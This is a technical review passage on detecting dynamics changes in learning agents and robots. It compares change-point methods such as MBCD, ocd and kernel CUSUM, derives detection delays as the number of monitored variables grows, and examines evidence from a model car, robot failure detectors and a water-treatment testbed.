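An agent that adapts all the time needs no threshold and can follow slow drift. Meta-learning can prepare an agent for this by training it on many contexts so that it adjusts quickly to a new one. Alegre and colleagues compared MBCD with two meta-learning methods. GrBAL learns a world model that fits new dynamics after a few training steps on recent data, and ReBAL uses a recurrent network that adjusts through its memory.

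After training each method for 60,000 steps, the researchers disabled a random joint of Half-Cheetah every 100 steps. MBCD earned more reward than the meta-learners, but its results varied more. Part of its advantage came from how it chose actions, since a version that planned with its world models, as the meta-learners do, earned less than the standard version. In mazes unlike those used in training, MBCD's performance dropped briefly, while the meta-learners performed badly. Meta-learning is therefore a good option only when engineers can anticipate the kinds of change.

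Dick and colleagues found a similar limit in 3RL, which combines a recurrent network with stored experience. On Half-Cheetah, it learned one policy that worked fairly well on every task, whereas methods that detected the task could learn a separate policy for each.

The changing-wind study of 2023 found the opposite. Its own method, LCPO, uses no change-points. It trains a single policy on recent data while preventing the policy's actions from changing much in past conditions that were clearly different from the current ones. LCPO had the best overall score of the methods that learned as they went. Compared with MBCD, it reduced the latency of the slowest requests by more than a third on one of two real server workloads and by 9% to 14% on the other. LCPO needs to observe the condition that is changing, such as the wind or the server load, so a robot with no sensor for motor health could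 not use it to handle a hidden motor fault.

The most direct comparison holds the learner fixed and turns the detection on or off. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. A fixed neural network computes features, and a Bayesian update refits a linear layer at every step. As evidence builds up, each new observation moves the estimate less. At every step ARCADE also checks whether the dynamics have just changed. If so, it multiplies the precision (the inverse of the variance) of its old estimate by a factor below 1, so that new data count for more. It keeps several possible histories of changes at once and weights them by how well they explain the data.

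In each of ten 120-step runs, the researchers pushed the cart and made both the cart and the pole 10% lighter at steps 0, 40 and 80. The cumulative prediction error was 24.0 without adaptation, 10.3 with continuous updating, and 5.8 with both continuous updating and detection. Detection clearly helped, but the continuous learner was a weak baseline because it gave old and new data equal weight for the whole run. A learner that gradually discounted old data might have closed much of the gap. The comparison also measured only prediction, not how well the pole stayed up.

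Another safety drawback of continuous adaptation is that it produces no alarm, so nothing prompts the agent to use a fallback or an operator to inspect the machine. Running a detector alongside it would help, but the detector would also have to compare the data with an older model, because the adapting model may adjust to the change before much evidence of it builds up.

### When forgetting hurts

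In CAWM's tests, forgetting helped only when the change was severe. When Yang made gravity 1.5 times as strong instead of doubling it, passive retraining returned to about 900, while forgetting levelled off at about 716.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) studied this more thoroughly in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DreamerV3 walkers on either the full history or only the newest 10,000 transitions, with five runs per condition. They applied the limit throughout, without waiting for an alarm.

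| Change | Return with full history | Return with newest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| one motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 |
| motor strength alternating every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 |
| none | 936 | 735 |

Judging by the last row, a false alarm might reduce CAWM's return by about a fifth for as long as nothing changes, because CAWM keeps its limit on the buffer after the alarm. When the old dynamics keep coming back, the agent loses about 190 points by forgetting, because it has discarded data that it will need again.

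The size of the change matters as well. In a separate set of runs, forgetting reduced the return by 154 when the motors kept 60% of their strength, but raised it by 68 when they kept 50%. A simple formula explains the direction of this effect. Suppose the agent estimates one number by averaging N noisy readings, of which a fraction ρ are old and wrong by M. Keeping only the newest w readings lowers the squared error if

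(ρ² − ρ_w²)M² > σ²(1/w − 1/N),

where ρ_w is the fraction of old readings among those it keeps, and σ is the noise in one reading. The left side is the bias that forgetting removes, and the right side is the extra noise from having fewer readings. With 150,000 old readings and 10,000 new ones, forgetting the old ones pays as soon as M exceeds about 1% of σ. The walker needed a far larger change, presumably because 10,000 transitions are plenty for one average but too few to train a world model and a policy. The formula is therefore no guide to where a designer should set the limit.

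Forgetting also hurt more consistently than it helped. With recurring changes, it reduced a simulated cheetah's return by 126 and the return of TD-MPC2, another model-based learning algorithm, by 123. After permanent damage, it raised the cheetah's return by 184 but TD-MPC2's by only 8, which could be due to chance. A buffer that kept a varied sample of the whole history was often a good compromise. It scored 387 with half-strength motors and 484 with alternating ones, though it too lost about 120 points when nothing changed.

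Forgetting is more useful when it is well timed. In the separate set of runs with half-strength motors, clearing the buffer once when the change happened gave a return of 425, compared with 288 for the permanent limit and 220 for the full history. This supports using an alarm to trigger forgetting, and suggests that CAWM might do better if it let the buffer grow again afterwards. But when motor strength alternated, clearing the buffer once gave a return 175 points lower than keeping everything.

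Yang and colleagues also tried to decide from recorded data whether the agent should forget its old data. For each joint, they estimated how much its speed changed per unit of commanded action, a rough measure of motor strength, and looked for jumps between episodes. The method placed the permanent loss of strength one episode late in all five runs. It then based the decision on the estimated size of the change and how well the age of the data separated old dynamics from new. It made the better choice in only three of those five runs, and in 19 of 24 overall, even though it could look back over each completed record. A running agent would also have to guess whether the old dynamics will return, because the prediction errors at the moment of the alarm would look the same either way. An operator who knows that a payload comes off at the end of the day could tell the agent to keep the old data.

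## How the delay grows with the number of monitored variables

MBCD's world model for its simulated robot predicts 18 values at every step, and a model that predicts camera images may predict thousands. Alegre and colleagues suggest that the extra variables do not slow detection. They cite Healy's proof that the number of variables does not affect how long a multivariate CUSUM takes to detect a shift in the mean of a multivariate normal distribution. The proof applies only if the direction of the shift is known in advance, meaning which residuals rise, which fall, and in what proportions.

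### Why a known direction removes the problem

Suppose a world model produces p independent residuals with unit variance, and a fault moves their means from zero to θ₁, …, θₚ. The total shift is

ϑ = √(θ₁² + … + θₚ²),

and the log-likelihood ratio of one reading is

L = θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ − ϑ²/2.

The weighted sum in this formula is a single normal variable. Dividing it by ϑ gives it unit variance, and the fault then moves its mean from 0 to ϑ. The multivariate CUSUM is therefore the same as an ordinary CUSUM on one residual whose mean shifts by ϑ. The KL divergence is ϑ²/2 for any p, so the delay does not depend on p either.

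MBCD has this advantage when a fault recurs, because the stored model of that fault supplies the new means at every step. It has no such model for a new fault, so the size of shift it can detect depends heavily on the number of variables, p. With the robot's setting of δ = 2, its "new context" sum rises only if the squared residuals, which add up to p + ϑ² on average, exceed 4p. The shift ϑ therefore has to exceed √(3p), which is 7.3 standard deviations for 18 variables but 55 for 1,000.

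### Adding before squaring, and squaring before adding

Suppose a detector monitors 1,000 residuals at ten readings a second and is allowed one false alarm a day, so that log M = log 864,000 ≈ 13.7. A fault causes a shift with a Euclidean norm of 1 standard deviation, which could be one residual shifting by a full standard deviation or all 1,000 shifting by about 0.03 each. If the direction of the shift is known, the KL divergence is 0.5 in either case and the delay is about 27 readings, the same as for a single variable.

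A detector that does not know the direction can add up the last m readings of each variable and then square the sums. If S₁, …, Sₚ are the sums, its statistic is

Q = (S₁² + … + Sₚ²) / m.

Before a fault, Q has a chi-squared distribution with mean p and standard deviation √(2p), which is about 45 here. If the fault began m readings ago, it adds mϑ² to Q on average. Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, base their threshold on a standard bound, by which Q exceeds

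p + 2√(p log M) + 2 log M

with probability at most 1/M. The margin above p is about 234 + 27 = 261. The fault adds 1 to Q per reading, so the delay is about 260 readings.

A detector that monitors a single scalar loss does these steps in the opposite order. It squares the residuals of each reading and adds them up, then monitors the sum over time. The sum has a mean of 1,000 before the fault and 1,001 after it, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift is 0.022 standard deviations and the KL divergence is 1/4,000, which gives a delay of about 55,000 readings.

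| Method | Delay in readings | p = 18 | p = 100 | p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direction known | 2 log M / ϑ² | 27 | 27 | 27 (2.7 seconds) |
| add readings, then square | (2√(p log M) + 2 log M) / ϑ² | 59 | 101 | 260 (26 seconds) |
| square each reading, then add | 4p log M / ϑ⁴ | 980 | 5,500 | 55,000 (an hour and a half) |

The order of adding and squaring matters because noise is as often positive as negative. When the detector adds readings first, much of the noise cancels while the shift accumulates. If it squares them first, the noise can't cancel this way because squares are never negative.

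All three figures are first-order approximations. The 27 and the 55,000 come from dividing log M by the KL divergence, which overstates the delay for small shifts. The Brownian approximation gives 24 and about 18,000, so detection from the scalar loss would probably take half an hour rather than an hour and a half. Both calculations treat the sum of 1,000 squares as normally distributed. The 260 is based on the assumptions that the alarm comes when the average of Q reaches the threshold and that the detector adds up exactly the readings since the fault. A real detector has to try many starting times, which requires a higher threshold, but the chi-squared bound is loose, and the exact distribution would give about 225.

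The scalar loss is much better at detecting large faults than small ones, because its delay falls with the fourth power of the shift. Doubling the shift cuts its delay by a factor of 16, compared with a factor of four for the other two methods. This may be why CAWM could detect doubled gravity from a single training loss, although that loss is not simply a sum of squared residuals.

Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, proved a general form of this weakness. They considered detectors that reduce each reading to its log-likelihood under the old distribution, which for normal data amounts to a sum of squares. If d is the number of variables and the KL divergence between old and new distributions (added up in both directions) stays fixed, then

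(shift in the mean log-likelihood)² / (variance of the log-likelihood) ≤ C/d,

where C depends only on that divergence. The variance is d/2, so each extra variable adds noise. This happens even when the detector knows the old distribution exactly. In simulations with 1 to 128 variables, two standard tests on 500 readings from before the change and 500 from after it lost much of their power as the number of variables grew. Alippi and colleagues warn that the loss can be harmful with as few as ten variables. Their theorem limits detectors that monitor this one number, and other detectors can do better.

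Extra variables lengthen the delay only if they carry little information about the fault. If a fault shifts every residual by 0.5, then ϑ² = p/4, and all three delays get shorter as p grows. Adding a thousand camera pixels to a detector for weak knee motors would probably lengthen the delay.

Adding readings first assumes that the shift keeps the same direction, which can be false on a walking robot. A weak knee motor makes the leg lag behind its prediction on both the forward and the backward swing, so the residual changes sign twice in every stride and the sums largely cancel, though the squares don't. One remedy is to multiply each joint's residual by the sign of its command before adding, so that a weak motor always shifts the result the same way.

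### A detector for few or many changed variables

The detector of Chen and colleagues, called ocd, is designed for shifts of unknown direction that may affect one variable or all of them. It works like this:

1. Each variable has its own set of CUSUMs, tuned to upward and downward shifts of several sizes. The time since a CUSUM last reset to zero is a guess at how long ago a change began.
2. The largest of all these sums can raise an alarm by itself. This suits a fault concentrated in one variable.
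3. For each CUSUM, ocd adds up every other variable over the same stretch of time, squares the sums and totals them, much like Q. This suits a fault spread over many variables.
4. It also calculates a version of that total that leaves out variables with small sums. This removes much of the noise when only some of the variables have changed.

The ocd algorithm raises an alarm when any of the three statistics crosses its threshold. Because it takes its starting times from the CUSUMs, it needs no fixed window and doesn't have to store a growing number of old readings.

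Chen and colleagues prove their guarantees for a slight variant of ocd. Its mean time to false alarm is at least the chosen M, and the chance of a false alarm in the first m readings is at most m/(4M). The proof assumes that readings are independent and normal, with a known mean before the change, and that the variables are uncorrelated with unit variance. The thresholds have to allow for every variable and every size of shift, which raises the margin from 261 to about 372 in the example with 1,000 variables. The delay would rise roughly in proportion.

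Apart from logarithmic factors, the average delay is at most of the order of √p/ϑ² when the shift is spread over many of the p variables and s/ϑ² when it affects only s of them. The two bounds are equal when s = √p, which is about 32 for 1,000 variables.

A rough calculation shows where the s comes from. Suppose the fault shifts s variables equally, and the detector runs a CUSUM for every possible choice of variables and signs. The threshold for each CUSUM must then rise by the logarithm of the number of choices. With 1,000 variables and a total shift of 1, the delay is about 43 readings if one variable changes, 150 if ten do, and 246 if twenty do. Beyond twenty, searching for the affected variables soon becomes slower than using Q, which takes 260 readings without searching. Not knowing which single sensor has failed therefore adds only about 16 readings to the delay, compared with more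 than 200 for not knowing the direction of a widespread change.

The √p rate applies only to the average delay. For the worst-case delay in Lorden's sense, the proven upper bound is of order s/ϑ² however large s is. If all 1,000 variables shift, s equals p, so this bound grows with p instead of √p, though the true worst-case delay may be shorter. The worst case matters for faults that tend to follow unusual readings, such as a gearbox that strips during a hard landing.

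### Simulated delays

Chen and colleagues simulated ocd with thresholds set to give one false alarm in about 5,000 readings. They compared it with three other methods, including one by Xie and Siegmund that considers only the last 200 readings. These are average delays over 200 runs with a total shift of 1:

| Variables | Variables that change | ocd | Xie and Siegmund's method |
|---|---|---|---|
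| 100 | 5 | 47 | 47 |
| 100 | 100 | 74 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 67 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 44 | 136 | 149 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 361 | 1,020 |

With 20 times as many variables, the delay in detecting a change in all of them grew 4.8-fold, close to the predicted factor of √20, or about 4.5. The delay for a change in five variables grew by less than 50%.

The estimate of 260 readings for 1,000 variables is probably somewhat too low. With one false alarm in 5,000 readings, the same calculation gives delays of 75 readings for 100 variables and 278 for 2,000, while the simulated delays were 74 and 361.

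The method with a window of 200 readings was slow to detect changes when the evidence took longer than that to build up. With 2,000 changed variables and a total shift of 0.25, its average delay was 5,064 readings, no better than waiting for a false alarm. ocd was faster but still took 3,437. For larger shifts the delays were much closer, and Chan's method, which also uses a window of 200, was often slightly faster than ocd when few variables changed.

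*A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (Moen, 2025) tested ocd against a new method that compares the readings before and after a small set of candidate change-points. The candidates lie roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on readings in the past, so there are about 40 of them after 864,000 readings. If at least half of the readings come from before the change, some candidate always lies at least half as far back as the change but no further back than it, so the test keeps most of its power despite the coarse spacing.

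With 100 variables, in runs of 2,000 readings with about a 5% chance of a false alarm, the new method, ocd and the others had similar average delays, except for a method by Mei, which was much slower to detect large shifts. With 1,000 variables, Moen's method was faster than ocd when up to 100 variables changed, while the two methods with fixed windows did best when all 1,000 changed. But those runs were only 200 readings long, to keep the computation manageable, so they give little evidence about small, widespread shifts, which would take longer than that to detect.

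### Which rates no detector can beat

Moen's method has a proven delay of order √(p log τ)/ϑ² for widespread changes, where τ is the time of the change. When only k variables change, the order is the larger of

k log(ep log τ / k²) / ϑ² and log τ / ϑ².

Moen also proves a lower bound on the delay. For any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, some changes of the given size will probably take at least a constant times √p/ϑ² to detect, or a constant times k log(ep/k²)/ϑ² when k is below √p. The upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of about log τ. Moen suspects this gap exists at least partly because the lower bound is too loose. For a single variable, an earlier lower bound removes this gap.

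A better statistic therefore cannot remove the square-root-of-p limit on detecting widespread shifts of unknown direction. Strictly, the limit applies only to detectors that must also learn the old mean. Moen's theorem does not prove that ocd is optimal, because ocd is given the old mean and uses a different false-alarm criterion, the mean time to false alarm. Still, ocd's average delay has nearly the same form as the limit. Chen and colleagues point to a matching lower bound only for p = 1.

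The lower bound also limits detection in a robot that has just been switched on. If the fault comes before the detector has collected a number of normal readings that is also of order √p/ϑ², no detector of this kind can find it reliably, however long it waits, because it has too little normal data for comparison.

Changes in correlation are harder still. Suppose two knees have independent errors until a loose body panel makes them rise and fall together. Each residual has the same distribution as before, and the average sum of squares is unchanged. Alippi and colleagues note that monitoring each variable separately can't reveal such a change. Moen's method can compare whole covariance matrices, with a delay of order p/ω² when p is large, where ω is the relative size of the change. A lower bound matches this, up to a logarithmic factor, for widespread changes with ω no greater than ½. The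 delay thus grows with p itself, and the computation per reading grows with p³.

### Calibration with many variables

Small errors in a world model add up across variables just as small shifts do. If each of 1,000 residuals has a bias of 0.1 standard deviations, the total bias is 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2. A detector that adds readings before squaring would raise a false alarm after about 26 readings. A scalar loss is more sensitive to errors in the predicted spread. If the true standard deviations are 1% larger than the model predicts, the sum of squares averages 1,020 instead of 1,000, an increase 20 times as large as the one caused by the fault in the example. A CUSUM tuned to that fault would raise a false alarm within about 1,400 readings, or a little over two minutes.

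Moen's method avoids constant bias by estimating the old mean from the data. In Moen's test with an unknown old mean, ocd estimated the mean from the first 334 readings and had longer delays than the grid method.

Correlated residuals need further calibration. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the covariance from normal data and using it to transform the variables to remove the correlation. For 1,000 variables, the covariance matrix has 500,500 separate entries. In one experiment, Alippi and colleagues estimated the old distribution from 100 training readings per variable. The same ratio would require 100,000 readings here, or nearly three hours of normal operation at ten readings a second, and those readings would have to cover the robot's usual range of movements.

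The proven thresholds for ocd are conservative, so Chen and colleagues set the practical ones by simulation. To get an average of M readings between false alarms, they simulate data without a change and choose thresholds that a fraction 1/e of the runs never cross in M readings. This is the fraction expected if false alarms occur at random. The method worked well for a target of 5,000 readings. For one false alarm a day, each simulated run would need 864,000 readings of every variable, and the result would still depend on the assumption that real residuals are independent and normal.

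Computation is less of an obstacle. In the worst case, ocd keeps about 20 million running sums for 1,000 variables, because it stores one for nearly every pair of variables at each size of shift. Moen's method needs about 40,000 after a day. In Moen's timings, both methods' time per reading grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables, so ocd's worst case seems uncommon.

### What a latent space can hide

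Many world models compress each observation into a smaller set of learned variables, called a latent space. Monitoring those variables reduces p, which should shorten the delay if the fault still shows up in them. But compression can only lose information, so the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is never larger for the compressed readings than for the original ones. It is zero if the encoder discards everything that the fault changes, and then no detector that receives only the latent variables can detect the fault.

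Suppose a linear encoder reduces the 1,000 residuals to 50 uncorrelated ones with unit variance. If it preserves the whole shift, adding before squaring takes about 80 readings, compared with 260 without compression. If the encoder keeps 50 random directions, it preserves only 5% of ϑ² on average, and the delay grows to about 1,600 readings. Compression shortens the delay in this example only if at least 30% of ϑ² survives.

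A learned encoder is trained on data from normal operation, so it may drop a combination of joint angles that hardly varies on a healthy robot, even though a sagging leg would change exactly that combination. This might partly explain why the image-based detectors barely responded to stiffer joints. The simulations by Chen and colleagues and by Moen used the original variables, so they provide no evidence on how much a real encoder loses. Engineers could measure the loss directly by imposing known faults and comparing the shifts before and after encoding. They would have to repeat this calibration whenever they retrain the encoder, because retraining changes what the latent variables mean.

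### Kernel tests

Kernel tests can detect changes of any kind, including changes in correlation or in the shape of a distribution. The kernel CUSUM of Flynn and Yoo uses a function k(x, y) that is large when two readings are similar. It takes two new readings, x₀ and x₁, and two stored normal ones, y₀ and y₁, and adds

k(x₀, x₁) + k(y₀, y₁) − k(x₀, y₁) − k(x₁, y₀) − δ

to its running sum. Before a change the average increment is −δ. After a change, new readings resemble one another more than they resemble the stored ones, so the first four terms have a positive average, the squared kernel distance. The sum then climbs if this distance exceeds δ.

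The number of variables does not appear in Flynn and Yoo's bounds, but it affects the kernel distance. Their kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), and they tested it with four variables. With 1,000 unit-variance residuals, the squared distance between two ordinary readings is typically 2,000, so the kernel is about e^−1000, which is effectively zero with or without a fault. A wider kernel avoids this, but even at the best width, the squared kernel distance for a total shift of 1 is only about 0.0004. The same kind of approximation that gave 55,000 readings for the scalar loss gives about 220,000 readings, or six hours, for the kernel CUSUM. With δ set to half the squared distance, Flynn and Yoo's proven bound guarantees detection only within about 40 years, which is far too loose to be useful here.

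This kernel CUSUM is slow largely because it compares only two new readings at a time. Random Fourier features replace the kernel with an explicit list of numbers for each reading, so the detector can average these lists over long stretches before comparing them. *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, by Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), uses them in a detector that needs no stored normal data and no fixed window. Its memory and computing time per reading grow only logarithmically, and its delay is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst case, up to constants. The delay can still be long when the fault barely changes the kernel distance. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) describes how using more features makes the approximation more accurate but takes more memory and computation.

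### Learning or calculating the direction

In principle, score-based CUSUM avoids the dimension penalty. With exact scores, it would detect the change in the example after about 27 readings, like ordinary CUSUM. But it has to learn the direction of the change from recordings of the fault.

The number of recordings needed grows with p. If the detector estimates the direction by averaging n readings taken during an earlier occurrence of the fault, the estimate has a squared error of about p/n, and the delay becomes roughly

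27 × (1 + p/n) readings.

With 1,000 variables, the delay would be 30 readings if 10,000 readings had been recorded, 55 if 1,000 had, and 300 if 100 had. With fewer than about 120 recorded readings, it would be better to ignore them and use Q. A neural network could need more data than a simple average, or less if it exploits some structure in the fault. The same reasoning applies to MBCD's stored models of earlier contexts.

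For some faults, an engineer can calculate the direction without recordings. For example, the world model can predict the effect of a motor running at half strength by repeating each step with that motor's command halved, if it is accurate for the smaller command. A robot with 12 motors could run 12 CUSUMs, one for each motor. Running 12 at once raises the threshold by log 12 ≈ 2.5, so a fault with a total shift of 1 would take about 32 readings to detect, however many variables the model predicts. Faults that nobody listed would still need a detector such as ocd.

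## Evidence from physical robots and recorded real-world data

Researchers have tried change and failure detectors on a model car, robot arms, recordings of human movement, health data and a water-treatment plant. The tests show that such detectors can respond to real sensors and hardware. However, the researchers don't report both an average delay from a known change and a mean time to false alarm for any of these tests, so the results are hard to compare with calculated delays, such as 27 readings at one false alarm a day.

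### A model car with less grip

Domberg and Schildbach tested only one physical robot, a one-tenth-scale car whose controller ran 20 times a second. The car's world model and policy had trained in a simulator for 10 million steps. They describe one run with each of two changes. The first was moving the trained agent from the simulator to the real car, and the second was putting socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. They also weakened a joint of a two-legged walker and slowed three motors of an ANYmal quadruped, but only in simulation.

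The detector applies its three-standard-deviation rule separately to the error in the predicted sensor readings and the error in the predicted reward. After the move to the real car, the sensor error rose immediately and the reward fell soon afterwards. The car drove jerkily and crashed, and the alarm started a new round of training. The car took about 8 minutes to drive steadily and more than half an hour to earn as much reward as in the simulator. This change was easy to detect because a simulator differs from a real car in many ways at once.

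The socks were a harder test. The reward fell by about 20% because the car sometimes spun in corners, yet the average sensor error hardly rose. The error in the predicted turning speed rose sharply, but averaging it with the errors in the other variables hid the increase. Theory predicts this weakness in detectors that monitor one combined number. A separate residual for each variable would probably have revealed the loss of grip. The agent did start a second round of training, but Domberg and Schildbach don't say which of the two errors triggered it.

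They also don't report the detection delay in seconds or the number of false alarms. If the sensor error were normally distributed, 0.27% of its values would lie beyond the limit by chance, or about one every 18 seconds. These values would cluster, since each is an average over 15 steps and shares 14 of them with the next. Separate false alarms might therefore occur about once a minute, which would be far too often for a robot that stops or retrains at every alarm.

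### Detecting task failure

Runtime failure detectors for learned robot policies predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether its dynamics have changed. A robot can fail with unchanged dynamics, for example because it grips an object badly, and it can succeed with a slightly weak motor. A good failure detector would not flag the weak motor, so its accuracy is poor evidence of how well it detects a dynamics shift.

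Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested a detector called FIPER on policies that imitate human demonstrations. FIPER combines two scores:

- The first measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. A network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs, and it copies them badly when the observations are unfamiliar.
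- The second measures how widely the policy's proposed actions scatter when it generates many for the same situation.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high over a recent window. Neither score measures the difference between a predicted next state and the actual one, so a weak motor would affect the scores only by changing the observations and the proposed actions.

Two of the five tasks used real robots. An arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape in one, and a mobile robot pushed a chair in the other. The researchers changed the chair's starting position and the rope's starting shape, and they also twisted the rope so that it bent differently. Only the twist altered the dynamics, and the results do not separate its effect from that of the rope's starting shape.

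FIPER's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag, was 85% for the rope and 96% for the chair. Its false alarm rate in successful runs was therefore at most 30% for the rope and 8% for the chair. In the failed runs that it caught, the alarm came on average after 33% of the maximum run length for the rope and 27% for the chair.

Across all five tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. If chance alarms are equally common in failed runs, about a third of the failures would have been flagged without any real warning sign. The thresholds used for these results carry no guarantee. With either of two thresholds that carry one, FIPER flagged fewer successes (13% to 16%), but it also caught fewer failures (59% to 72%) and caught them later.

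The guarantee comes from conformal prediction. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states its usual form, that the chance of any false alarm during a successful run is at most δ. This assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are independent and come from the same distribution, an assumption that a new object or a different room can break. That may be why FIPER flagged more than 10% of successes even with the guaranteed thresholds, although Römer and colleagues set δ between 1% and 10%.

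They also had only ten successful runs for calibration on each real robot. The highest score in an eleventh successful run exceeds those of the other ten with probability 1/11, or 9%, so ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below that. If each run lasts a minute, limiting false alarms to one a day would require at least 1,439 successful calibration runs.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested several scores for detecting failures on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. The hardware tests used 50 runs, and the simulated tests used 2,000. In some runs a person pulled the towel away after the first fold. In others the towel started crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or was an unfamiliar colour. None of these changes affected the robot's body.

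The best score in each hardware setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 74%. An engineer would have to choose one score in advance, so accuracy in practice would probably be lower. When thresholds came from familiar settings, some scores flagged nearly every successful run in unfamiliar settings. Thresholds based on successful runs in the unfamiliar setting worked better, but an engineer can collect those runs only after learning that the setting has changed.

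Both studies measure detection time from the start of the run, not from when something went wrong. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm often coincided with a visible failure, such as a botched fold, which leaves little time to prevent it. Computing time adds to the delay. One rival detector took 1.45 seconds per step, so the researchers left it out of the hardware tests. Their own preferred score took about 0.04 seconds.

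A detector can instead guarantee a low rate of missed warnings. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one that raises an alarm when the robot's state is close to states that people have marked as errors. The chance that it fails to warn by the time a person would have is at most ε, but lowering ε can cause more false alarms. The method needs recorded errors, and its guarantee can be met even if the warning comes only at the moment of the error.

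### Changes in recordings of people

Chen and colleagues tested their score-based CUSUM on motion-capture recordings, which give 93 joint angles about 120 times a second. The changes were from running to basketball, from running to jumping, and from basketball to jumping. They used the same threshold throughout, and the alarm came shortly after each change. They don't report the delays or false-alarm rates for these recordings, which are too short to measure false alarms well. Ten seconds without a false alarm shows with 95% confidence only that the mean time to false alarm is more than about 3 seconds.

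The detector partly failed on the change from basketball to jumping. The average increment should become positive after a change, but here it stayed slightly negative. Random fluctuations brought the sum to the threshold, as they do in false alarms, so the detector might well miss the same change another time.

A change of activity also differs from a fault, because someone who stops running and starts jumping still has the same muscles and joints. The change is closer to a new policy than to new dynamics. The recordings contain joint angles but not the commands sent to the muscles, so a detector can't tell a new policy from new dynamics.

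Data from the Intern Health Study may contain natural changes. In 2018, the study used an app to send activity suggestions to interns, who are newly qualified doctors, in the United States for 26 weeks. Each intern had a one-in-four chance of receiving a suggestion each week. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a decision problem in which the state consists of recent step counts, sleep and mood, the action is whether to send a suggestion, and the reward is the week's average step count. The effect of the suggestions could change if interns get used to them or feel overwhelmed.

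Their test looks for a change in the optimal Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. For each candidate week u, they estimate one Q-function from the earlier data and another from the later data. They then calculate

√((u − T₀)(T − u)) / (T − T₀) · average of |Q_before(s, a) − Q_after(s, a)|,

where T₀ and T are the first and last weeks of the data, and the average is over all the recorded states and actions. The first factor reduces the weight of candidates near either end, where one of the two estimates has little data behind it. The test statistic is the largest value over all the candidates. To find out how large it would get by chance, the researchers recalculate it many times with random noise that imitates the estimation error.

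If the dynamics and the reward function stay the same, so does the optimal Q-function. A change in the optimal Q-function is therefore evidence that at least one of them has changed, but it doesn't show which. The test can also miss a change in the dynamics that leaves the optimal Q-function unchanged. The researchers chose the Q-function partly because it gives one number for each state and action, whereas a test of the dynamics must compare whole distributions of next states.

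The test is retrospective because it needs data from after week u to decide whether anything changed then. It also limits the chance of a false alarm only in a single analysis of a finished record and doesn't limit the rate of false alarms during continuous monitoring. To find the latest change, Li and colleagues first test the last five weeks of data, then lengthen that period one week at a time until the test detects a change.

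They searched the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how well different policies would have done. The last column shows the effect of learning a policy only from data after the detected change:

| Specialty | Interns | Latest change found | Effect on estimated daily steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | week 16 | +129 to +168 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | week 17 | −112 to −42 |
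| Family practice | 125 | none | 0 |

Discarding the older data helped in emergency medicine but hurt in paediatrics. The researchers think paediatrics had at least two changes, and that the later one largely reversed the earlier one and made the old data useful again. The effects are at most about 2% of the step count, and they are estimates from recorded data, since no interns followed the new policies. The extra steps in emergency medicine are indirect evidence of a real change, but nobody knows whether it happened in week 16. If it did, an analysis at the end of week 22 would detect it six weeks late.

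### A false-alarm target in a water-treatment plant

In *Time Constant*, Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024) monitored two valves and two pumps in a working water-treatment testbed by measuring how long each device took to switch on or off. The switch-on time is how long a related sensor, such as a flow meter, takes to cover 90% of its range. One CUSUM adds up unusually long times and another adds up unusually short ones, after allowing for half a standard deviation of normal variation. They chose thresholds that kept the false-alarm rate on recorded data to at most 2% in each direction.

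The example is a valve that takes 17.8 seconds to open on average. A single opening that takes less than 13.6 or more than 25.5 seconds raises an alarm. If the valve became 3 seconds slower, each opening would add about 1.9 seconds to the sum, and the alarm would come at the fourth opening. The delay therefore depends on how often the plant uses the valve. If the valve opens every 20 minutes, detecting the slowdown would take at least an hour.

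The 2% limit is also less strict than it sounds. If it applies to each operation, and all four devices switch on and off once every 20 minutes, it allows about one false alarm an hour.

The researchers then ran the detector in the live plant for 10 hours and staged 521 attacks. Besides using CUSUM, the detector checked for operations that remained incomplete or took too long.

| Staged attack | Number | Detected by CUSUM | Detected by any check |
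|---|---|---|---|
| Device switched on and off repeatedly | 105 | 96% | 100% |
| Sensor reading frozen while a device switches | 62 | 95% | 97% |
| Sensor reading replaced by a false curve while a device switches | 53 | 83% | 83% |
| Device status and sensor readings both faked | 117 | 55% | 89% |
| Device put in manual mode and sent one command | 116 | 52% | 53% |
| Readings of two sensors swapped | 39 | 28% | 31% |
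| Flow readings held constant | 29 | 14% | 17% |

The detector did well when an attack altered how a device seemed to respond to a command, which is the closest of these cases to a dynamics shift. But most of the attacks faked signals or misused commands, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting worn valves and pumps.

The last two rows suggest that some detections were due to chance. These attacks involve no switching, so Ahmed and colleagues expected the detector to miss them, yet it raised alarms in 31% and 17% of cases. Some attacks may have overlapped with ordinary switching. Other alarms may have been false, or may have been delayed responses to earlier attacks, since a new attack came every 69 seconds on average. The researchers report neither a false-alarm rate for the live plant nor a detection delay.

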